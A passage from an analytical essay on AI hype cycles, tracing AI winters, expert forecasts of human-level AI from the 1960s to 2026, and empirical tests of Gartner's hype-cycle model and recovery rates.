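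Changes of name can also hide failures. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen found that none of their 16 charts mentioned the Semantic Web, a plan launched in 2001 to make web pages readable by software agents acting for their users. The plan produced a surge of research between 2000 and 2010, then faded. The ACM's classification files it under information systems, so it rarely appears in histories of AI as either a forgotten advance or a disappointment.

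### Judging a method and judging a field

The sceptics were largely right about expert systems as a business. Lighthill's judgement also holds up well on several points. He reported a general view among people who studied the subject that nobody would build a broad, self-organising system with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, and nobody did. He expected AI to split into specialised areas tied to their applications. By the time conference attendance recovered, researchers had moved from two dominant general meetings to about a dozen specialised ones. According to Agar, Lighthill said in 1986 that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

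Lighthill correctly saw that the methods of his day needed people to supply detailed knowledge, but he underestimated how much a program could learn from data. He wrote in 1972 that programs could learn to recognise words from examples only if the vocabulary was exceedingly small, "like the decimal digits". IBM had a 5,000-word system twelve years later. He also wrote that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", but banks were using it on cheques 24 years later. The handwriting example is weaker because he gave no deadline and reading ten digits is much easier than reading a letter.

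Specialists also mistook the failures of existing systems for evidence that an approach could not work. In a standard 1983 AI textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed networks that learn from a random starting point in two sentences, because no attempt to build one had met with "any degree of success". This summarised past results fairly but was a poor guide to the next few years. Some people had likewise taken the ALPAC report's judgement of the systems of 1966 to mean that machine translation was impossible.

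Optimists about AI in general still had to choose a method, and many chose badly. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which began in the boom, set out to encode enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading. Lenat estimated this would take about 2,000 years of human effort. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but it never achieved this goal. In 1996 the researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that companies which ignored software agents "may be committing commercial hara-kiri", but three years later said in a co-written article that expectations had been too high. A textbook chapter from 1996 treated artificial life, the simulation of evolving organisms, as one of the three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic reasoning and neural networks, but artificial life soon faded as a discipline.

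Even researchers who bet correctly on neural networks had to be patient. The networks remained marginal until the 2010s, despite their use in cheque readers and a burst of interest in the mid-1990s. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a few months applying them to speech recognition at Microsoft and matched a system that the company had been developing for more than a decade. The most dramatic demonstration came in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet easily won a leading image-recognition competition, 26 years after the *Nature* paper on back-propagation.

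## What AI experts predicted in booms and in troughs

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually a human adult's. If experts overreact to disappointment, their timelines should lengthen too much when sentiment falls and shorten again later. This is hard to check for the AI winters because very few people published timelines during them. The milder dips in sentiment in 2024 and 2025 are much better documented.

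### Forecasts from the first boom

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People still quote this as a classic example of overconfidence. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought it less extravagant in context. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving unusual problems and dealing with customers face to face. But this qualifies his economic forecast more than his technical one, since he still wrongly predicted that machines would be able to do all of this work by 1980.

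Another famous forecast may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article had serious errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take between about 13 and 30 years. In 1962 he expected an "explosive development in science" in 1978, with machines designing better machines. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. The milestones differ a little, but between 1962 and 1970 his predicted date moved 16 years later. This happened before the British and American funding changes of the 1970s, so a forecast can slip simply because time passes and nobody has built the machine.

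These men were not typical of their field. The AI researcher Donald Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Respondents were asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence, according to *Michie Survey* by AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasts. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the 63 answers: nobody chose five years, one chose 10, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50, and 26 chose more than 50. The median answer was therefore 50 years, but the poll offered nothing between 20 and 50, so some respondents may have had 30 or 40 in mind.

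The 17 respondents who chose 20 years or less had been proved wrong by 1992. Those who chose 50 years were also wrong, because no such system existed in 2022. The largest group, which chose more than 50 years, was right. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that this is surprising for a period known for its absurd optimism. The trough doesn't explain the respondents' caution, because they answered before the Lighthill report came out.

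### Ninety-five predictions, cut to 65

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, paid two contractors to collect dated predictions of human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 of them. The most common forecast was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. The paper concluded that experts contradicted one another, and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

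Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that the column they had used separated people who relied on expert opinion, their own or someone else's, from people who gave other reasons for their predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

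Armstrong also sorted the predictions by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% placed AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people who were neither researchers nor futurists. These percentages come from small samples.

The comparison with failed predictions has a subtler flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed. Ten-year predictions are a third of the total but half of the failures, because they come due first. If the failures resemble the whole collection, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the way people make predictions must have changed over time.

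For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey averages and entries that were not about general AI, and added some missing predictions, leaving 65. For each, it recorded the earliest year by which the person's statement implied that AI was more likely than not. The median was 2024 for predictions made before 2000 and 2042 for those made since. However, both groups placed AI a similar number of years ahead, and the correlation between when people made a prediction and how far ahead they placed AI was only 0.13.

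The exceptions are the six predictions from before 1980. All six put AI closer than the collection's median of 30 years away. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be 1.6%, the same as six coin tosses all coming up heads.

| Period | Evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1980 | Six published predictions | All under 30 years ahead |
| 1972 | Michie's poll, 63 answers | Median of 50 years |
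| 1971 to 1992 | Three published predictions | Too few for a useful median |
| 2005 onwards | Ten surveys that AI Impacts compared with Michie's | Commonly 20 to 40 years |

AI Impacts thought the steady distance over the decades was some evidence against the forecasters' accuracy, but not strong evidence, because a reasonable forecast can behave the same way. Someone who sees a 2.3% chance of AI arriving in any given year has a median forecast of 30 years ahead. If ten years pass without AI, and nothing else changes their mind, their median is still 30 years ahead.

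Forecasts of narrower tasks are easier to score, and researchers' forecasts of these tasks erred in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded predictions that machine-learning researchers had made in 2016. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026, and it did so in 2021. They also expected machines to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. Neither had happened when Asterisk graded the predictions. General optimism or pessimism about AI cannot explain why the same group was too cautious about some tasks and too hopeful about others.

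### Silence in the troughs

It is hard to say how the AI winters affected timelines, mainly because only three published predictions in the collection date from between 1971 and 1992 (the table's third row). That period includes both of the winters in popular histories and the boom between them. Moravec made two of the predictions, and the AI scientist David Waltz made the other. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate for the human brain, so they depended little on whether expert systems were selling. Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey conducted between Michie's and 2005.

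He also concluded that the 1980s boom was mostly about narrow commercial programs. Few experts then expected human-level AI soon, because they had learned from the failed forecasts of the 1960s. If that is right, the collapse of the expert-systems market gave them little reason to revise their timelines.

Published predictions could also have stayed the same while opinion changed. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 20 expect human-level AI in 20 years and publish that forecast, while 80 expect it in 60 years and publish nothing. Then 15 of the optimists become disappointed, adopt the longer forecast and stop publishing. The published median is still 20 years, even though the share of the field that believes it has fallen from 20% to 5%.

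There is some evidence that people who volunteer predictions are unusual. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates, typically by about a decade. Cautious researchers also published few dates during the first boom. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Pierce gave no date, so a collection of dated predictions would include the optimists on that panel but not him.

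Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. It also matters that MIRI collected the predictions, because its network overlapped heavily with the last two sources. The collection is good evidence that a few prominent people were too optimistic in the 1960s, but it cannot show what the field believed in 1975 or 1990.

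### Summer 2024

Forecasters now publish and revise their timelines much more often, so researchers can follow the same people through a fall in sentiment. There have been three clear falls since 2024. None was a speculative bust, because funding for AI kept growing throughout.

In the summer of 2024, The Economist published *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, which argued that most technologies that fall into a trough never climb out. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two forecasters with unusually full records, did not lengthen their timelines that year. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the dates by which each gave AGI an even chance of arriving, where AGI means roughly AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 throughout 2024. Lifland's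 moved from 2038 in January to 2035 mid-year and 2032 in December.

Lifland attributed the change in mid-2024 at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines, so sentiment may have influenced him, but it came from his colleagues rather than the business press. Kokotajlo and Lifland are also hardly typical, since both were closely involved in AI forecasting and went on to co-write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development within a few years.

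AI progress sped up within weeks of the summer of 2024, when the mood had suggested it was stalling. In September OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on 40 tests, rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024 and has risen two to three times faster since reasoning models arrived.

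### From GPT-5 to the market fall of November 2025

Reasoning models caused a burst of optimism. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. The mood turned in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many people considered it a flop. In November AI shares fell amid worries that companies were spending too much on data centres.

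This time forecasters did push their dates back. The table gives the median date for AGI according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and the forecasting platform Metaculus, where about 1,800 people have answered the question. Metaculus defines AGI differently, so the changes in its date are more comparable with the others' than the date itself is.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
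| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | July 2031 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | November 2033 |
| March to April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | September 2032 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland began lengthening their timelines before enthusiasm for AI declined. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, when enthusiasm for reasoning models was near its height. Lifland moved his to 2033 in July, the month before GPT-5 was released, after correcting errors in his forecasting model and seeing evidence that AI could slow programmers down. In November, Kokotajlo said that events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and Lifland cited early results from a new model. Neither gave falling share prices as a reason.

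Ryan Greenblatt explained why he lowered his forecasts after GPT-5 in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year, he had put the chance of AI fully automating AI research and development by the start of 2029 at 25%. He lowered that to 15%, and lowered the chance of it happening by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

Greenblatt lengthened his timeline even though measured progress had accelerated. He relied on time horizons estimated by the research organisation METR, which times human professionals on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long the professionals take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but in 2025 they were doubling about every 135 days. Greenblatt had thought much faster progress than this plausible, with horizons reaching eight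 hours by August. That had not happened, so lengthening his timeline was a reasonable response to the evidence.

His next forecast was too cautious. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years, a little more than a fourfold rise each year. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, it was doubling every four months, an eightfold rise each year. The best models could often complete tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours, about the longest that METR's tasks could measure.

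The public reacted to GPT-5 much more strongly than Greenblatt did, who expected progress to continue at about the rate of the previous two years. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) describes a story common among journalists and academics, that GPT-5 was a massive failure and showed that AI progress had more or less stopped. He later noted that the model had been exactly on the existing trend.

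News coverage also exaggerated how much the specialists had changed their minds. Lifland and colleagues complained that newspapers including the Guardian had compared the most likely year in their old forecast with a median-based date from their new one. When a forecast allows for the possibility of much later dates, the most likely year comes well before the median, so this comparison would show a delay even if nobody had revised their forecast. Some articles also mistook Lifland's settings in the new model for Kokotajlo's, which made the apparent change larger.

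### Were the longer timelines justified?

Wiblin gave several technical reasons for the pessimism of late 2025. Companies had trained reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. Many people had hoped that the skill would carry over to messier work, but the models did not suddenly become good at booking flights or organising events. More than two-thirds of the gains also seemed to come from letting models think for longer, which costs money with every question. Companies could go from almost no thinking time to a minute of it, but the world did not have enough chips to repeat that increase several times.

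In July 2026 Wiblin partly withdrew the argument about cost, because a Redwood Research analysis had found that AI's cost for a successful task stayed at about 3% of a human's, even as the tasks got longer. Models' reasoning had grown longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks.

His point about messy work has held up better. In an experiment he described in July 2026, an AI system ran a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

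Programmers changed their minds faster than forecasters did. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) slop, and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he called them a "powerful alien tool". Many other programmers had the same experience in December with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Yet the latest dates in the table are from January 2026. Wiblin published his explanation of why timelines had lengthened at the end of that month, and has since called it perhaps his worst-timed work.

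The forecasts then moved partway back toward earlier dates. The median on the Metaculus question was April 2033 in late February 2026 and September 2032 in mid-March, according to copies kept by the Longterm Wiki. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They gave METR's latest measurements as a main reason, and Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo. By then, the Metaculus median had reversed half of its change since the start of 2025, Lifland's had reversed half or slightly more, and Kokotajlo's a little less than half.

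Lifland's median forecast moved four years later between April and November 2025, then a year and a half earlier by the following April. Overreaction would produce a swing like this, but so would careful forecasting if bad news were followed by good news, and one reversal is not enough to tell which happened. The large changes do show how weakly the evidence constrained the date.

Some of the lengthening of timelines also looks correct. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress was running at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. In April 2025, Lifland thought his model's dates were too early, and his own forecast for a superhuman programmer was 2030, more than a year later. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate. Forecasters who doubted the most aggressive dates in early 2025 were right, even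 though AI was improving faster than before.

### Forecasts in late 2026

By July 2026, Wiblin's timeline had shortened by about a year since January, which he thought was fairly typical of the people he read. He thought AI could plausibly automate AI research and development fully in 2028, but saw a real chance that this would take until the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone was the end of 2028, according to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox.

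In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, or the speed-up that AI gives programmers led to almost the same date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers. But all three methods use the same underlying model, and Kokotajlo chose the settings himself, which makes their agreement less impressive. He and his co-authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

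The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier forecasts did not make this clear, so a small change between April and August may partly reflect a change in what was being forecast. As of late November, the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their forecasts, had not published a newer update to its timelines.

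### Capability and valuation

Some sceptics in 2025 said that AI had stopped improving or could not do useful work. In January 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a test of the same name, made up of difficult questions from many academic fields. The best model at the time scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. The newer model could use tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but they still show that AI improved a great deal.

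The Remote Labor Index is a better test of the complaint that AI does well in exams and badly at work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, as judged by evaluators. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), when sentiment was low, and the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That score was strong evidence for the sceptics' view at the time. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

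Those who thought progress had stopped were therefore badly wrong. Sceptics who made the narrower claim in 2025 that AI would not replace most freelancers within a year were right about that year. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21% on the same index, and even the best model still fails on most of the projects. The scores don't show when AGI will arrive, since nobody knows which score on either test would correspond to it.

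Neither test shows whether AI companies were overvalued in November 2025, as some people thought. Models can improve quickly while competition drives down the price of using them, much as internet traffic grew while the owners of fibre networks went bankrupt. Revenue is more relevant. Wiblin estimated in July 2026 that the largest technology companies were spending about $600 billion on AI that year, and that their data centres would need to bring in roughly that much annually to earn a good return, because chips wear out. He expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an annual rate of more than $200 billion by the end of 2026. This is far more than most people had predicted, but only about a third of what he thought the investment required.

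## Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

In the summer of 2024, The Economist argued that most technologies that fall into the trough of Gartner's hype cycle never recover, contrary to the usual reading of the cycle. Some researchers have compared the curve with press coverage, web searches and patents for individual technologies. Others have used old hype cycle charts to trace what became of the technologies on them.

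### How Gartner places a technology

According to *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), Gartner's analysts reach a consensus on how much hype a technology is getting and how mature it is, then mark its position on a curve that has the same shape for every technology. They rely mostly on hype when placing new technologies, because they know little about how those technologies perform, and give more weight to maturity and adoption when placing older ones.

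The phases have no formula, but they do have some measurable features. At the peak, almost nobody has adopted the technology, and the first products are expensive. In 2002, for example, a Bluetooth headset cost $200, although Gartner expected the chips inside to end up costing about $5. Adoption is often well below 5% of the potential market when a technology starts up the slope, and about 30% when it reaches the plateau. An ordinary technology takes five to eight years to complete the cycle, but the fastest take two to four years and the slowest take one or two decades.

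Linden and Fenn wrote that "most technologies will inevitably progress through the pattern of overenthusiasm and disillusionment". In the hype cycle, recovery follows disillusionment. The model would therefore be wrong if most technologies spread without a peak and fall in enthusiasm, or if most of those that fell out of favor did not recover.

In practice the hype cycle is hard to disprove, because Gartner also lists many special cases. The last column of the table shows how someone counting recoveries years later might classify each one.

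| Gartner's term | What happens | Examples from 2003 | Likely entry in a later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track | People adopt it without much fanfare | Instant messaging, text messages | Success with no trough |
| Embedded | It becomes a feature of other products | Push technology | Disappearance |
| Split | It divides into several narrower ideas | Grid computing | Disappearance |
| Phoenix | It keeps moving between enthusiasm and disillusionment | Artificial intelligence, biometrics | Depends on the year |
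| Ghost | It works, but too few people want it | Video on demand, interactive television | Failure |
| Extinct | A competitor replaces it | Analogue high-definition television | Failure |

Gartner can use this list to explain almost any technology's history afterwards, but choosing the right label in advance is harder. Linden and Fenn conceded that the fastest technologies are difficult to spot early. In 2003 they classed video on demand as a ghost, though they allowed that ghosts sometimes re-emerge, and many people now use it to watch television.

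### Expectations plus maturity

The hype cycle is the sum of a hump-shaped curve for expectations and an S-shaped curve for the technology's maturity. The trough comes after excitement has faded but before the technology is good enough to attract attention on its merits. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen note that the interaction between the two curves determines how fast and severe the booms and busts are, and that researchers have barely worked out how.

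Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, tried to do so for technologies that come out of scientific research. They assumed that the total number of papers in a new field follows an S-curve,

C(t) = k / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where k is the eventual total, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint. The number of papers published each year is the slope of this curve, which is a hump. They also assumed that the yearly number of patents depends on all the knowledge accumulated so far, so it follows the S-curve itself after a delay. Adding yearly papers to yearly patents gives something that looks like Gartner's chart.

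Whether the sum has a trough depends on how far patents lag behind papers. Campani and Vaglio drew the patent plateau at half the height of the peak in papers. With those heights, their equations produce a trough only if the lag is longer than ln 8 / r, three times the initial doubling time of the yearly number of papers. If that number doubles every two years at first, patents have to lag by more than six years. With a shorter lag, the curve falls gradually from the peak to the plateau without rising again.

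A test of the model on organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs), now common in phone screens, used more than 8,000 papers and around 20,000 patents. Research took off in about 1990 and patenting in about 1995. Papers peaked and patents levelled off, as the model predicts, but there was no trough. The relative heights of the two curves also depend on a choice of scale, because papers and patents have no common unit, and neither measures what investors or customers expected. The exercise does show that timing alone can produce a trough. One of two equally good technologies could have a trough and the other not, only because engineers took different amounts of time to make use of the science.

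Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019), in *Opinion formation dynamics*, produced a trough without including maturity in their model. Favourable reports about an innovation collect in a public pool, and experts re-examine the oldest first. If a report has waited only a short time, it returns to the pool as if it were new. If it has waited beyond a certain limit, evidence of the innovation's faults has had time to emerge, and the experts discard it. At first no report has waited that long, so the pool grows. Waits lengthen as it grows, until a large batch of reports has passed the limit. The experts then discard them one after another, and the pool collapses. The delay in learning about faults causes the collapse, and its timing does not depend on how serious the faults are.

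It is also unclear what the height of Gartner's curve measures. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, point out that writers on the hype cycle use both expectations and visibility. These can move in opposite directions, because a scandal makes a technology more visible while lowering expectations. Linden and Fenn also write that press interest tends to vanish once a technology is fully mature and has millions of users. A researcher who counts news articles could therefore mistake a technology's success for disillusionment with it.

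### Tests on individual technologies

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For three of these technologies (tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared the charts with the numbers of news articles and web searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach", and recommended that Gartner use an explicit mathematical model to calculate each technology's position from data.

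This is better evidence about Gartner's placements than about whether technologies recover. Seven annual charts cover less time than Gartner gives many ordinary technologies to complete the cycle, and energy technologies are slower than most. Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert's 2016 review of research on the model used the same 46 technologies and three cases, so the two papers are effectively one test. According to Shi and Herniman, the review proposed looking for bursts of hype within ordinary adoption curves, for example in patenting or research spending. It also suggested that different groups may go through different hypes, because early adopters read technical publications and late adopters follow the mainstream press.

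Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. They concluded that "hype patterns indeed vary a lot", and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. Three cases are too few to estimate how often technologies recover, but they do cast doubt on a single curve for all technologies. A defender of Gartner could reply that it never promised that every curve would have the same height or speed.

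Some results are more favourable. Shi and Herniman describe a study in which Floortje Alkemade and Roald Suurs analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. Alkemade and Suurs found signs of a hype cycle in all three biofuel technologies they examined. Shi and Herniman think academic research has mostly confirmed that hype exists without explaining how it rises and falls. That seems right, and it matters for forecasting because evidence that people became too excited and then disappointed confirms only the left half of Gartner's curve. Anyone deciding whether to persist with a technology in a trough needs to know whether the recovery in the right half also happens.

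The most recent favourable test has the same difficulty in an extreme form. Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, scored the tone of tweets about ChatGPT and similar tools over the 100 days after ChatGPT's release, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average rose to about 0.37 around day 30, fell to about 0.24 a month later and settled near 0.27 by the third month. Truong interpreted these movements as the hype cycle's peak, trough and climb to the plateau.

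The recovery reversed less than a quarter of the fall, and Truong did not test whether another curve would fit as well. On this reading, generative AI had reached its plateau of productivity by early March 2023, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4. That was only about three months after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, whereas even Gartner's fastest technologies take two years to reach the plateau. Truong also matched 28 emotions in the tweets to the stages of grief, putting joy and pride under "shock", which suggests how easily a flexible scheme of stages can fit any data.

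### Counting the technologies on old charts

Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, found no retrospective of Gartner's yearly chart of emerging technologies, so he wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which Machine Learning Times carried. The first chart, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which became commonplace, and emergent computing, which people have largely forgotten. Speech recognition seemed almost ready but took decades longer to mature.

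Mullany found that few technologies had gone through an identifiable hype cycle. *Worth Reading* (2020), a blog post on the review, says that many "just die" while others progress unnoticed. Icon Ventures said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well". Mullany also found that Gartner had missed most of the important technologies adopted since 2000 while they were still new. Any count based on Gartner's charts therefore leaves out technologies that succeeded without appearing on one.

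The Economist extended this work in a 2024 article and found that about a fifth of technologies complete the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough do not rise again.

Suppose that every technology that rises from the trough completes the cycle. Out of 100 technologies, 20 complete it, and they make up 40% of those that entered the trough. So 50 entered the trough, 30 of them never rose again, and the other 50 had no trough. Gartner claims that most technologies go through disillusionment, but in this case only about half would, and one in five would follow the whole curve.

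*Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen, 2020) studied 151 technologies on Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017. Truong cites it as having demonstrated that most of them moved through all five stages before achieving widespread acceptance. But the paper's summary describes six ways of ranking the technologies and mentions no test of whether they passed through the stages. A high rank can't mean that a technology has completed the cycle, because quantum computing and human augmentation are among the paper's top three and neither was close to widespread acceptance by 2017. The study should not count as evidence for Gartner's cycle until someone produces the stage-by-stage figures.

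Dahlen (2025), in *The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line*, states that 31% of technologies at the peak reach mainstream adoption, and that those that do take more than seven years on average. The post gives no sample, period or definition of mainstream adoption, so readers cannot check the 31% figure. It is also not directly comparable with The Economist's rate, which covers technologies already in the trough.

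### How reliable is the six-in-ten figure?

The Economist's estimate is the closest available to a base rate for recovery, but it has several weaknesses, including that Gartner chose the sample. TechHQ's *The most hype-worthy AI trends of 2020, according to Gartner* (2020) reports that the firm assessed more than 1,700 technologies that year and put 30 on its emerging-technologies chart, picking those it thought would be most transformative over the next decade. Information Age's *3 mega-trends that will drive digital business into the next decade* reports that in 2017 Gartner looked for technologies that promised a strong competitive advantage within five to ten years. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear, because Gartner's picks may be better than the average technology or may just be the most overhyped.

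In 2019 Gartner also began using the emerging-technologies chart mainly for technologies it had not featured before, so it dropped most of the 2018 entries. Gartner (2019) said that this "does not mean that those technologies have ceased to be important". Anyone who counted every disappearance from the chart as a failure would mistake this editorial change for a wave of failures.

Each placement also depends on judgement. Linden and Fenn noted that speech recognition in 2003 could be on the slope in call centres and in the trough on desktop computers. Analysts also change their minds. In June 2024 Gartner moved cloud AI services, which let companies rent AI software over the internet, from the slope back to the bottom of the trough, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud AI Services Slide Back to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). A researcher who counted arrival on the slope as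 recovery would have recorded a success before that date and perhaps a failure after it.

Timing matters more than either of these, because some technologies in a trough today will recover later, and any count made now includes them among the failures. Suppose five technologies enter the trough every year for 20 years, and 60% of them eventually recover, each after exactly ten years. At the end of the period, only the 50 that entered in the first decade have had time to recover, and 30 of them have. The other 70% of the technologies look like permanent failures, although the true failure rate is 40%.

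Real recoveries don't all take ten years, but the error is always in this direction, and it is larger when many of the technologies entered the trough recently. Counting only technologies that entered the trough at least 15 or 20 years earlier would reduce the error, but the sample would be smaller and chance would matter more. If The Economist's figure rested on 50 technologies, for example, sampling error would give a range of roughly 46% to 74%, and the range would be wider with fewer technologies.

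Some technologies, such as expert systems, recover under new names, so anyone who searches for the old name misses the recovery. Broad categories, in contrast, hide some failures. Analogue high-definition television died out because a digital version replaced it, but someone tracking high-definition television as a whole would record a success.

Whether a technology had a bust can even depend on what you track. The Economist described solar power as having had none, which is reasonable if you track installed capacity. But shares in solar manufacturers collapsed after 2008, so an investor would count solar power among the technologies that crashed and later recovered. The internet likewise had a bust if measured by the Nasdaq but not by traffic. Reclassifying a few such well-known successes from "no trough" to "recovered" would noticeably change the recovery rate.

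The figure is therefore best read as rough evidence that many technologies that enter a trough do not recover within the period studied, though a substantial minority do. The data are too imprecise to distinguish a failure rate of 60% from one of 50%, and they do not support a starting assumption that 90% fail or that 90% recover.

### What being in a trough implies

A trough is a bad sign only if technologies that enter one succeed less often than those that do not, so even an accurate recovery rate would not show whether it is. In the example of 100 technologies, 20 of the 50 that entered the trough eventually became widely used. If 20 of the other 50 did too, a trough would not help predict success. If 35 did, a trough would be a bad sign, and if only ten did, it would be a mildly encouraging one. The Economist's two figures are compatible with all three possibilities.

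A trough therefore doesn't show that a technology will succeed or that it is certain to fail. Enthusiasts who say that every great technology went through one are looking only at the survivors, and they are also wrong, because text messaging succeeded without one. Sceptics who cite the six-in-ten figure have a stronger case, but that figure still leaves a 40% chance of recovery. Many investors would back several technologies with those odds if the successes were large enough.

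The rate also doesn't show when recovery will happen. Gartner's range for completing the cycle is two years to two decades, which is too wide to help a company that can fund only three more years of research. Recovery here means recovery in adoption or reputation, which may not repay the original investors.

### Gartner's case, and its 2026 chart for AI

In 2003 Gartner drew a more modest lesson from the hype cycle than many readers have. Linden and Fenn advised companies not to adopt a technology just because it was at the peak, or abandon one just because it was in the trough. They called the hype cycle "a useful educational tool" and recommended other methods, such as scorecards, for deciding which technologies to put first. They also argued that the older models of performance and adoption give little information about a technology's early life. Shi and Herniman similarly argue that a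 curve fitted to adoption has little or no predictive power before anyone has adopted the product.

This advice is sensible whether or not technologies recover, so the failed tests hardly weaken it. They do more to undermine the claim Gartner now makes to clients on its website, that the method offers "a view of how a technology or application will evolve over time". Such a view is a forecast, and it will usually be wrong if only about a fifth of technologies follow the curve.

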